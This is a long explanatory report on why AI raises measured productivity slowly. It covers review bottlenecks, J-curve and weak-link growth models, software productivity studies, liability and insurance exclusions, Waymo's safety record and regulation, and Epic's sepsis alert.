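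Somebody has to check the agent's work. Suppose an adjuster takes 20 minutes to settle a routine claim and 12 minutes to check the agent's version, and has to redo one claim in ten from the beginning. The average claim now takes the adjuster 14 minutes, a saving of only 30%, even though the agent finishes its part in seconds. To save more, the insurer has to check fewer claims, and it needs a record of the agent's errors to know which ones it can safely skip.

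Checking AI output takes skill as well as time. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 programmers in which the less experienced used AI most, but the experienced got the productivity gains. This may be because experienced programmers can spot wrong answers more easily.

Finally, the insurer has to redesign jobs. Six minutes saved on each claim does not raise output if adjusters spend it on longer breaks or slower emails. The company gains when it gives each adjuster more claims, or moves some of them to work that has been waiting. It will probably have to negotiate these changes with the staff. (Some forecasters expect future AI workers to fit into a company without any of this.)

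### The productivity J-curve

Cleaning records and writing procedures creates something valuable, but official statistics mostly don't count it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the effect of this omission on measured productivity when a general purpose technology arrives. The measurements understate productivity growth in the early years and overstate it later, so the measured line on a chart dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

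Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year. In the first year of an AI project, ten of them stop their usual work to prepare data and design new procedures. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But the firm now also has working procedures. If these are worth ten units, it has produced as much in total as before.

The next year all 100 employees return to their usual work, and the new procedures help them produce 115 units. Measured productivity rises 28% from its low point. This exaggerates the improvement because part of the extra output is a return on the earlier investment, just as some of a factory's output is a return on its machines. Statisticians who never counted the investment will attribute that part to greater efficiency.

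The effect seems to have been large for computers. Counting the unmeasured investment that went with computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. They measure productivity as output per unit of labour and capital combined. A working-paper version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018), puts the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. Together, the two figures imply that official statistics were still understating productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates, decades after firms began buying computers. The working paper also found that the effect of AI-related investment was small but growing.

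The J-curve is easy to misuse as an excuse, because measured productivity would be low both during the dip and if the technology were disappointing. Firms' behavior helps distinguish the two. An insurer that has moved a tenth of its staff onto rebuilding the claims process may be in the dip, while one that bought chatbot subscriptions and changed nothing else isn't making the investment that would produce a later rise.

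### What one slow step does to the total

Even when AI is perfectly integrated, some steps remain slower than others. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and six to test, ten in all. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, discovery takes 0.4 years and the total falls to 6.4. Making discovery ten times as fast again would save only about four more months, and even instant discovery would leave the six years of testing. Halving the testing time instead would cut the total from 6.4 years to 3.4.

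Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a step takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. For the drug, *f* is 0.4 and *s* is 10, so development becomes about 1.56 times as fast.

This arithmetic counts only the speed of discovery. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so a model that picked better candidates could help even if every trial took as long as before. If AI raised the success rate from, say, one candidate in ten to two in ten, the same testing capacity would yield twice as many drugs. An improvement in an early step can therefore relieve a later one, but only if it raises quality. Sending more candidates of the same quality to the same trial centres would just lengthen the queue.

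### Weak links in an economy

Years of work on one drug simply add up, but in most production the steps can partly replace each other. An insurer with very good fraud detection, for example, can manage with fewer investigators. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity formula:

*Y* = (Σ *a*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub><sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

Here *Y* is total output, *x*<sub>i</sub> is the amount of task *i* done, and *a*<sub>i</sub> is its weight, with all the weights adding up to one. *ρ* (rho) describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Economists usually convert it into the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about *σ*% more of it relative to the other.

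If two tasks have equal weight and each starts at one unit, output also starts at one. Suppose AI then improves one task a hundredfold. If *ρ* is −1, the sum in brackets is half of 1/100 plus half of 1, or 0.505, and output is 1/0.505, or about 1.98. As *ρ* approaches 0, output approaches the square root of 100 × 1, which is 10.

| Elasticity *σ* | *ρ* | Output after a hundredfold improvement in one task | Output if that task becomes unlimited |
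|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | No limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 50.5 | No limit |

When the elasticity is below one, economists call the tasks *complements*, and the unimproved task caps output. They also call that task a *weak link*.

These results assume that everybody stays in the same job. If workers start evenly split between the two tasks and can switch, the best arrangement with *ρ* at −1 leaves only one in eleven on the improved task and moves the rest to the other. Output then rises to 3.3 times its original level instead of 1.98 times. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so the whole difference comes from reassigning workers.

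Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied the formula with *ρ* below zero to AI. They linked it to *Baumol's cost disease*, the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while the share of slower ones rises. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Nearly everything ends up automated, yet growth stays steady and workers still earn about two thirds of national income. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on the few things that still need human labour.

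In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, one of the three, tries to work out what this means for the coming decades. Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. US income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, including the decades in which desktop computers became some 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, gives two of Jones's calculations. Unlimited free software would add about 2% to the US economy, since that is roughly software's share of it. Replacing all cognitive labour, which Jones takes to be half of the economy's inputs, would add 19%.

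The 19% figure depends heavily on the assumed elasticity, *σ*. In the two-task formula, an unlimited supply of one task raises output by 19% when *σ* is 0.2. Output would double if *σ* were 0.5 and would have no ceiling if *σ* were 1.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) attributes most past growth to giving machines new tasks. It estimates that 87% of US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, even with all the later improvements in machines. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research, similarly distinguishes AI becoming cheaper at tasks it already does from AI becoming more capable, which reduces the share of tasks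 that only people can do. When tasks are complements, cheaper AI alone soon gives little extra output.

Jones and Tonetti find that growth would reach only about 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead automated as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in their model would become infinite around 2060. They label the draft preliminary. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts their work with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In these models, weak links slow growth as long as some remain, and the disagreement is largely about how quickly AI could remove them.

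### How easily can tasks replace each other?

Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI across a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3 and offer evidence that it is below one. Estimates of how easily capital (machines, buildings and software) can replace labour average 0.3 in one review of many studies and range from 0.4 to 0.7 in recent papers. Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for individual tasks should be lower still, because firms that want to replace labour with capital can also switch more tasks to machines.

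Their other evidence is the share of US business income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have responded to falling computer prices by buying enough extra computers to raise that share.

Estimates of how well research staff can make up for a lack of computing power depend heavily on the model's assumptions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024, and its main model suggests that the two are strong substitutes. When the model accounts for the growing amount of computing power that frontier experiments need, the estimated elasticity of substitution drops to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve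 almost nothing without extra chips.

Past data may also be a poor guide to the effects of a very large change. *Comment on Barnett 2025* criticises a calculation of what would happen if the supply of remote workers grew a thousandfold. Output rises by a factor of 300 if the elasticity is assumed to be 10, but by a factor of only 1.5 to 3 if it is 0.5, depending on how many people change jobs. The critic objects that economists have observed only small changes in the supply of remote work. Firms would first use the extra workers where they are most useful, so the elasticity could start high and then fall quickly as those uses ran out.

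That objection weakens confident forecasts of explosive growth, but the same lack of data makes it risky to apply an estimate of 0.3 to a thousandfold change. Firms can also adjust more over longer periods. In a month, an insurer can do little with faster claim assessments except wait for its approvers, but in five years it can retrain them. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the next decade, a large amount by recent standards. They find that the cost disease reduces this gain only slightly if workers and capital can move freely between industries, or if consumers readily switch to the goods that become cheaper.

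### Much more code, a few more releases

Software is a good place to test the idea of weak links because programmers leave a record of each stage. They save related changes together as a *commit*, then submit finished work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main program. A *release* is a numbered version packaged for users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with other programmers at the time would have been misleading, because many of the others were probably using AI privately.

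The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work under a programmer's supervision; and agents that work alone. Together they raised commits by about 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50% and releases by 30%. The table gives the separate effects of the first two, about half a year after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
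|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost between the two stages. The commit figure includes commits made by agents working alone, but the release figure leaves out those agents' contribution because the researchers could not isolate it. Without those agents' commits, the rise in commits was about 140%.

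Programmers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look better than it is. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by about 23%, well below the effect of supervised agents. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials of autocomplete with 4,867 programmers and also found a gain. Programmers with access completed about 26% more tasks, with a wide margin of error.

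To estimate an elasticity, Demirer and colleagues applied the constant-elasticity formula at each stage in turn. They used only the results for autocomplete because it helps only with writing code, so any later gain must have started there. The best fit was an elasticity of 0.25, with three quarters of the weight at each stage on the output of the stage before. With those values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. They warn that the model is highly simplified, and they assumed the same values at every stage.

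Supervised agents exceeded that ceiling, raising releases by 20%, seemingly because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process as AI improves, so the gap between code and releases may narrow.

Software still needs users after it is released. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings in that time grew from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people have no more time to discover new apps than before, and the data cannot show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which employees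 may adopt faster because they can be required to use it.

### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests (code changes accepted into the company's software) per engineer each month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect.

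The researchers studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how much each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This separates the effect of the tools from anything that affected the whole company at once, such as pressure from the target.

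The company reached its goal after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Little changed at the time of the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, across all developers at once, and the researchers cannot tell how much of it was due to AI.

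A target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so that doesn't seem to have happened. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

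The company then ran short of people to check the code. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, partly because more developers were contributing, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review spread from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Late in the study, the company also began to let software approve some changes without a person.

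So the company got past the bottleneck by requiring less human checking. It is still unclear whether that was wise. The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones did not rise, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need quick repairs. Neither measure would catch faults that appear months later, or code that nobody at the company understands any more.

Jobs also changed. Managers, who had written little code before, increased their output by about 86% when they started using AI. Junior and senior engineers had similar gains to each other. The earlier study that Utrecht University described found that experienced programmers gained most, but it covered older tools.

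The two 2026 studies also give different explanations for why the gains grow over time. He et al. found that output rose with a developer's accumulated use of AI, and that users gained no more than non-users after each of three new model releases. Demirer et al. studied people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, in its first three weeks. This group's gains levelled off, then rose sharply when a better model appeared, a rise the researchers attribute mainly to the model. Neither result is decisive. He et al. had few non-users left to compare, and busy developers accumulate more use because they produce more. If learning matters most, firms will need time to benefit from each tool, however good, but if the models matter most, a new release could raise output quickly.

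### Can new firms skip the reorganisation?

A new firm has no old databases to connect or established jobs to redesign, so it could build its whole business around AI from the start. It could then take customers from older competitors, and the economy could change faster than the average company does. Similarly, with electricity, companies building new factories could design them around electric motors.

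Data from the customer-support company offer some evidence that old code limits the gains from AI. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44% in code collections created since 2022. In older ones the gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero, even though the same people were using the same tools. Newer collections also use more modern programming languages, so age may not be the whole explanation.

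However, a fresh start does not remove the later steps. The surge of new phone apps is a fair test, since many small developers can now publish an app without reorganising anything. They produced more apps but did not attract more use. The customer-support company also ran short of reviewers, although much of its code was new. A start-up whose agents write code faster than its founders can read it would also have to wait or check less.

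New firms have their own problems. A start-up insurer built around a claims agent would have clean data but very little of it, and no closed claims to test the agent on. It would also need a licence, financial reserves and customers willing to insure their homes with an unfamiliar company. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* lists possible causes of the long decline in the rate at which Americans start companies, including slower growth in the labour supply, slower spread of ideas from the most productive firms, and large companies that use government power to hold off competitors. AI could help ideas spread but may do little about the other causes.

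Even successful new firms take time to affect a market because they start small. If firms built around AI had 1% of a market and doubled their share every two years, they would need about eleven years to reach half of it. They could affect the market sooner by forcing older companies to copy them, but those companies would have to do the reorganisation that the new firms avoided.

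## When does legal liability slow adoption, and when does it help?

A firm that has reorganised its work around an AI tool still has to allow for the tool's expensive mistakes. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can deter the firm from using a useful tool. It can also make the tool easier to accept, because people know that someone will have to compensate them if a mistake harms them, and whoever has to pay has a reason to prevent mistakes.

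### Who pays when a balcony collapses?

Suppose a structural engineer uses AI software to check the design of a balcony. The software misses an overloaded beam, the engineer signs the drawings, and the balcony later collapses and injures a guest. Several branches of law affect who pays.

| Branch of law | What the person claiming money must show | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm | The building's owner, for ignoring cracks, or the software company, for careless testing |
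| Professional malpractice | A professional fell below the standard of competent colleagues | The engineer, for trusting the software without checking |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | The software company, in some cases even if it was careful |
| Contract | The other party broke a promise | The software company, but only to the engineer and up to any limit in the contract |

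The guest never signed a contract with the software company, so a clause limiting the company's liability does not stop the guest from suing it. But if the engineer compensates the guest and the contract limits the software company's share to a year's subscription, the engineer bears the rest.

AI makes the outcome of most of these claims harder to predict. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. It is also unclear how much checking a careful engineer should do when software is right 9,999 times in 10,000, since checking every beam by hand would remove the reason for buying it. The software company may also have built its product on another developer's model, which could bring that developer into the dispute.

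The standard of care can also push people to adopt a technology. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs responsible for coal barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". If AI checks of balconies become good and cheap, a court could find an engineer careless for not using one.

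### Dividing a loss between buyer and vendor

Suppose a tool saves its buyer $40 a case, after paying for the tool, but makes one mistake in every 10,000 cases, and each mistake costs $500,000. The expected loss from mistakes is $50 a case. A buyer who bears all of that loss would come out $10 a case behind on average, and so would decline the tool. If the vendor agrees to bear half, the buyer's share falls to $25 a case. The buyer would then gain $15 a case on average, and would accept.

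The total loss is still $50 a case, so the tool does more harm than good even though the buyer is now willing to use it. The deal has only moved $25 of the loss to the vendor. A vendor that works this out will raise its price by $25, and the buyer will decline again.

Splitting the loss between buyer and vendor helps more if it changes how the vendor behaves. Suppose the vendor could halve the error rate by spending $5 a case on testing. If the buyer bears every loss and cannot judge how good the testing is, the vendor has little reason to spend the money. If the vendor bears half, testing saves it $12.50 a case. The expected loss then falls to $25 a case, or $30 including the cost of testing, which makes the tool worth using.

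A buyer can plan more easily for a known share of a loss than for an unknown one. Suppose a small firm handles 1,000 cases a year, has $300,000 in reserve, and uses a system that makes a $500,000 mistake once in 10,000 cases. If the contract assigns the firm half the loss, a mistake costs it $250,000, which it can survive. If the contract is vague and a court is equally likely to put the whole loss on the firm or on the vendor, the firm's expected loss is still $25 a case, but each mistake has a 50% chance of bankrupting it, a risk of about one in twenty each year.

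Uncertainty about who will have to pay for a loss can also lead both sides to budget for it. Suppose the loss averages $50 a case, and the buyer and the vendor each think they have an 80% chance of having to pay all of it. The buyer sets aside $40 a case and the vendor adds $40 to its price, so together they budget $80. They would turn down a tool that saved $70 a case, even though using it would leave them $20 a case better off on average.

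### Why many copies of one model are hard to insure

Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a fixed premium. To cover the small firm's half share, an insurer would charge $25 a case plus something for expenses, profit and the chance that its estimate is wrong. If the premium is $32 a case, the firm still gains $8 a case and no longer risks bankruptcy.

This works well when mistakes happen independently. An insurer with 1,000 such firms as customers covers a million cases a year and expects to pay $25 million for about 100 mistakes. The number of mistakes would rarely rise above 130 by chance alone, and 130 mistakes would cost $32.5 million. The insurer collects $32 million in premiums, so it needs only a modest reserve.

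Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same model. In nine years out of ten it makes no mistakes, but in the tenth a faulty update causes 1,000 mistakes before anyone notices. The average is still 100 a year, but the bad year costs $250 million. Selling more policies does not help, because the new customers' tools would fail in the same year. Insurers manage a similar problem with hurricanes partly by covering buildings in many regions, but this would not offer the same protection against a faulty update to a popular AI model, which has users in all of those regions.

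Insurers also set prices from past claims, but developers replace models so often that last year's claims may involve a product nobody uses any more.

### What insurers now exclude

Until recently most business insurance did not mention AI, so an ordinary policy might have covered its mistakes. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, sometimes by covering it but more often by excluding it.

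In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies, which protect businesses against claims for injury and damage. Jones Day (2026) reports that the form excludes losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", and that the insurer Berkley has its own AI exclusion, which it calls "absolute". According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the standard form defines generative AI to include any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, so the exclusion would apply to most chatbots and the agents built on them.

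It is hard to tell how many businesses have lost cover. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that insurers were still deciding how broad their exclusions would be. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force in August, but that figure does not show what share of policies has an exclusion. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional errors, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

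Dedicated AI insurance has not filled the gap. The August count found no replacement for the excluded cover from an "admitted" insurer, meaning one licensed by the state. Specialist insurers outside that system can still sell AI policies, but Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says most companies have not bought one. Kenneally also says standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If so, insurers cannot rely only on the checks they use for hacking to price AI risk. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so it benefits if they believe this.

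The wording of AI exclusions in insurance policies will probably cause disputes. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) points out that AI now drafts marketing materials and screens job applicants, which makes it hard to say which losses arise out of it. If a chatbot drafted the email in which an engineer approved a balcony that later collapsed, the insurer might refuse to pay. Older policies without an exclusion may still cover some AI losses.

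When an insurer excludes AI-related claims from a policy, the business has the same liability but no insurer to share it. That should deter adoption, but only among businesses that know about the exclusion. Lucas reports that most insurance brokers' clients have not checked their cover, so some may be adopting AI faster than they would if they knew what it excluded.

### Who is the driver of a driverless car?

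A human driver is liable for careless driving, and the car's insurance usually pays. Software makes it less obvious who the driver is. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, a safety institute funded by US insurers, distinguishes several levels of automation. Widely sold systems such as Ford's BlueCruise require a person to stay alert and be ready to take over at any time, so that person is still the driver. A few systems let the person stop watching until the car signals for help, and after a crash the two sides could dispute whether it signaled in time.

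That argument doesn't arise with Waymo's taxis because nobody in the car is supposed to drive. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, develops the software, runs the fleet and holds the permits, so it cannot blame a customer for skipping a software update. Someone injured by one of its cars has an obvious company to sue, whether the claim is for careless operation or a defective product, and Waymo can argue with its suppliers afterwards.

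This arrangement also means that the same company bears the costs of safety and gets the benefits. A taxi company already pays for its human drivers' crashes, so it saves money if software crashes less. A carmaker that sold the same software to private owners might become liable for crashes that the owners' insurance now covers. It could then face more lawsuits than before even if its software halved the number of crashes, and the people who avoided a crash would not pay it for that benefit.

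### How safe the cars are

Waymo's own safety figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of about 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

Comparing Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers requires several adjustments. Waymo has to report far smaller bumps than most people do, and people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the unreported ones. It also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

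IIHS did its own comparison using older data, from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers started with 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' automated cars, and judged that a typical driver would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes.

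A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which sells insurance to insurers, measured liability more directly. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers.

These results apply only to Waymo because, as IIHS notes, other driverless-car companies do not publish their mileage. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that it has mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been involved in only a handful of deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

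### Where governments still refuse

By November 2026 Waymo operated in 15 US cities, but some places still kept it out despite clear liability and good safety figures. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes its exclusion there to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. In Massachusetts, a union representing more than 70,000 drivers objected to a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis, and the governor's office dropped it, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026). These opponents were mainly worried about drivers' jobs, so clear rules on who pays for a crash did not address their objections.

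The Minneapolis city council passed a rule requiring a person in every driverless car, which would have taken away much of the benefit of removing the driver. The mayor vetoed it, and in October the council failed to override the veto, FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reports. The rule's supporters plan to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

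On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes three Waymo cars entering a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no cars collided in the construction zone. Before it can return to the freeways, Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

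Waymo's safety record could not settle whether its cars were safe enough on freeways, because its comparison with human drivers leaves freeways out. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also stopped freeway rides in every other market. All its cars depend on the same software, so a fault in a few is a reason to doubt the rest. Having one company answer for the whole fleet makes it easier for an injured person to claim compensation and for a regulator to stop thousands of cars at once.

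### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has tried to settle by law one of the questions that American courts still face. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, updates rules from 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. From then on, software, including AI, counts as a product, and a company that sells it commercially is liable for harm from defects even if it was not at fault. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares this with the liability kettle makers already had. A company can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update while it still controls the software.

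Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. JPMorgan, for example, leaves losses from AI agents with its customers. If our insurer's claims agent wrongly refused a claim, the policyholder would have to rely on contract and insurance law. The directive therefore makes the law clearer for medical devices and driverless cars than for most office work.

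Some countries will miss the deadline. On 4 December Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky. A directive binds governments and does not by itself create duties between private parties, so a person suing a software company in Austria will mostly have to rely on the old law until parliament acts.

The European Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, argues in an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that this left gaps in the rules on who is responsible when several companies contribute to an AI system. Lawmakers disagree over whether to bring such rules back. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," one Green member told them, as quoted in *Von der Leyen's centrist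 allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The US states' suits against OpenAI

US state governments are using consumer protection law against AI developers. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the eight states' main claim is that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks. They allege that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others.

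The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to how ChatGPT works. Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing AI that improves itself unless the company can show that the AI is aligned with human values. Such an order could affect deployment much more than a fine, because it would limit which products OpenAI could build.

A state suing over misleading claims generally does not have to prove that the product injured a particular person, which is often the hardest part of a private lawsuit. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children, including parental controls, and will work with the states on industry-wide rules. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

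Lawsuits like these may change a product before a court decides them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content, and that all the incidents in the states' suits may predate it. Florida and several families had already sued, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for the change. The watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. States also won a settlement in August from Meta, which agreed to pay $18 billion and add safety measures for children to resolve claims by nearly every state over its social media platforms.

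### Evidence from older industries

Economists have measured both effects of liability in other industries. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared US manufacturers with different liability costs. Low and moderate costs went with more spending on product research, presumably because companies were trying to design safer products, but very high costs went with less spending. At the average level in their sample, liability raised the ratio of research spending to sales by 15%.

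*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) describes a case in which liability reduced innovation. Around 1990, lawsuits over faulty jaw implants bankrupted their maker, Vitek. Patients then sued Du Pont, which had supplied the Teflon. Du Pont won most of the cases, but only after years of expensive litigation, and suppliers became reluctant to sell materials to implant makers. Patents for new implants fell sharply compared with patents for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own inventions were largely unaffected.

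A developer that sells a general AI model to thousands of businesses is in a similar position to Du Pont. If medical customers account for 1% of its income but most of its legal risk, it may forbid medical use, and hospitals would lose access to the model even if they were willing to accept the risk. A cap on the developer's liability could keep it in the medical market, but would also weaken its incentive to make the model safer.

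Both studies measured invention, and liability could affect adoption differently. Economists may be able to test this effect more directly by comparing AI use in European countries that apply the new directive on time with use in late ones, such as Austria. They would need to look at products that can injure people, since the directive would have little effect on software that can only cause financial losses.

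## Why do institutions accept AI in some uses and refuse it in others?

A hospital may let an AI model draft discharge letters but not choose drugs, even if the model does both well. Such decisions depend on *institutional trust*, an organisation's readiness to rely on a system under its own standards of evidence and accountability. In other words, the system has to pass the organisation's tests, and somebody has to answer for its mistakes. (Political scientists use the same phrase for citizens' trust in parliaments and courts, which is a separate subject.)

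Institutional trust can differ from public opinion. A hospital might rely on scan-reading software that few patients have heard of, while forbidding its staff to use a chatbot that many patients like. Institutions can also trust a system more or less than it deserves. Hundreds of American hospitals relied on Epic's sepsis tool before anyone outside the company had tested it thoroughly.

### The sepsis alarm

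Epic's sepsis tool calculates a score from each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the tool on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

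| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Tool gave no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis tool missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. It flagged only 183 patients whose doctors had been slow to give antibiotics, the group an alarm could help most. It scored a hospital stay with sepsis higher than one without 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%.

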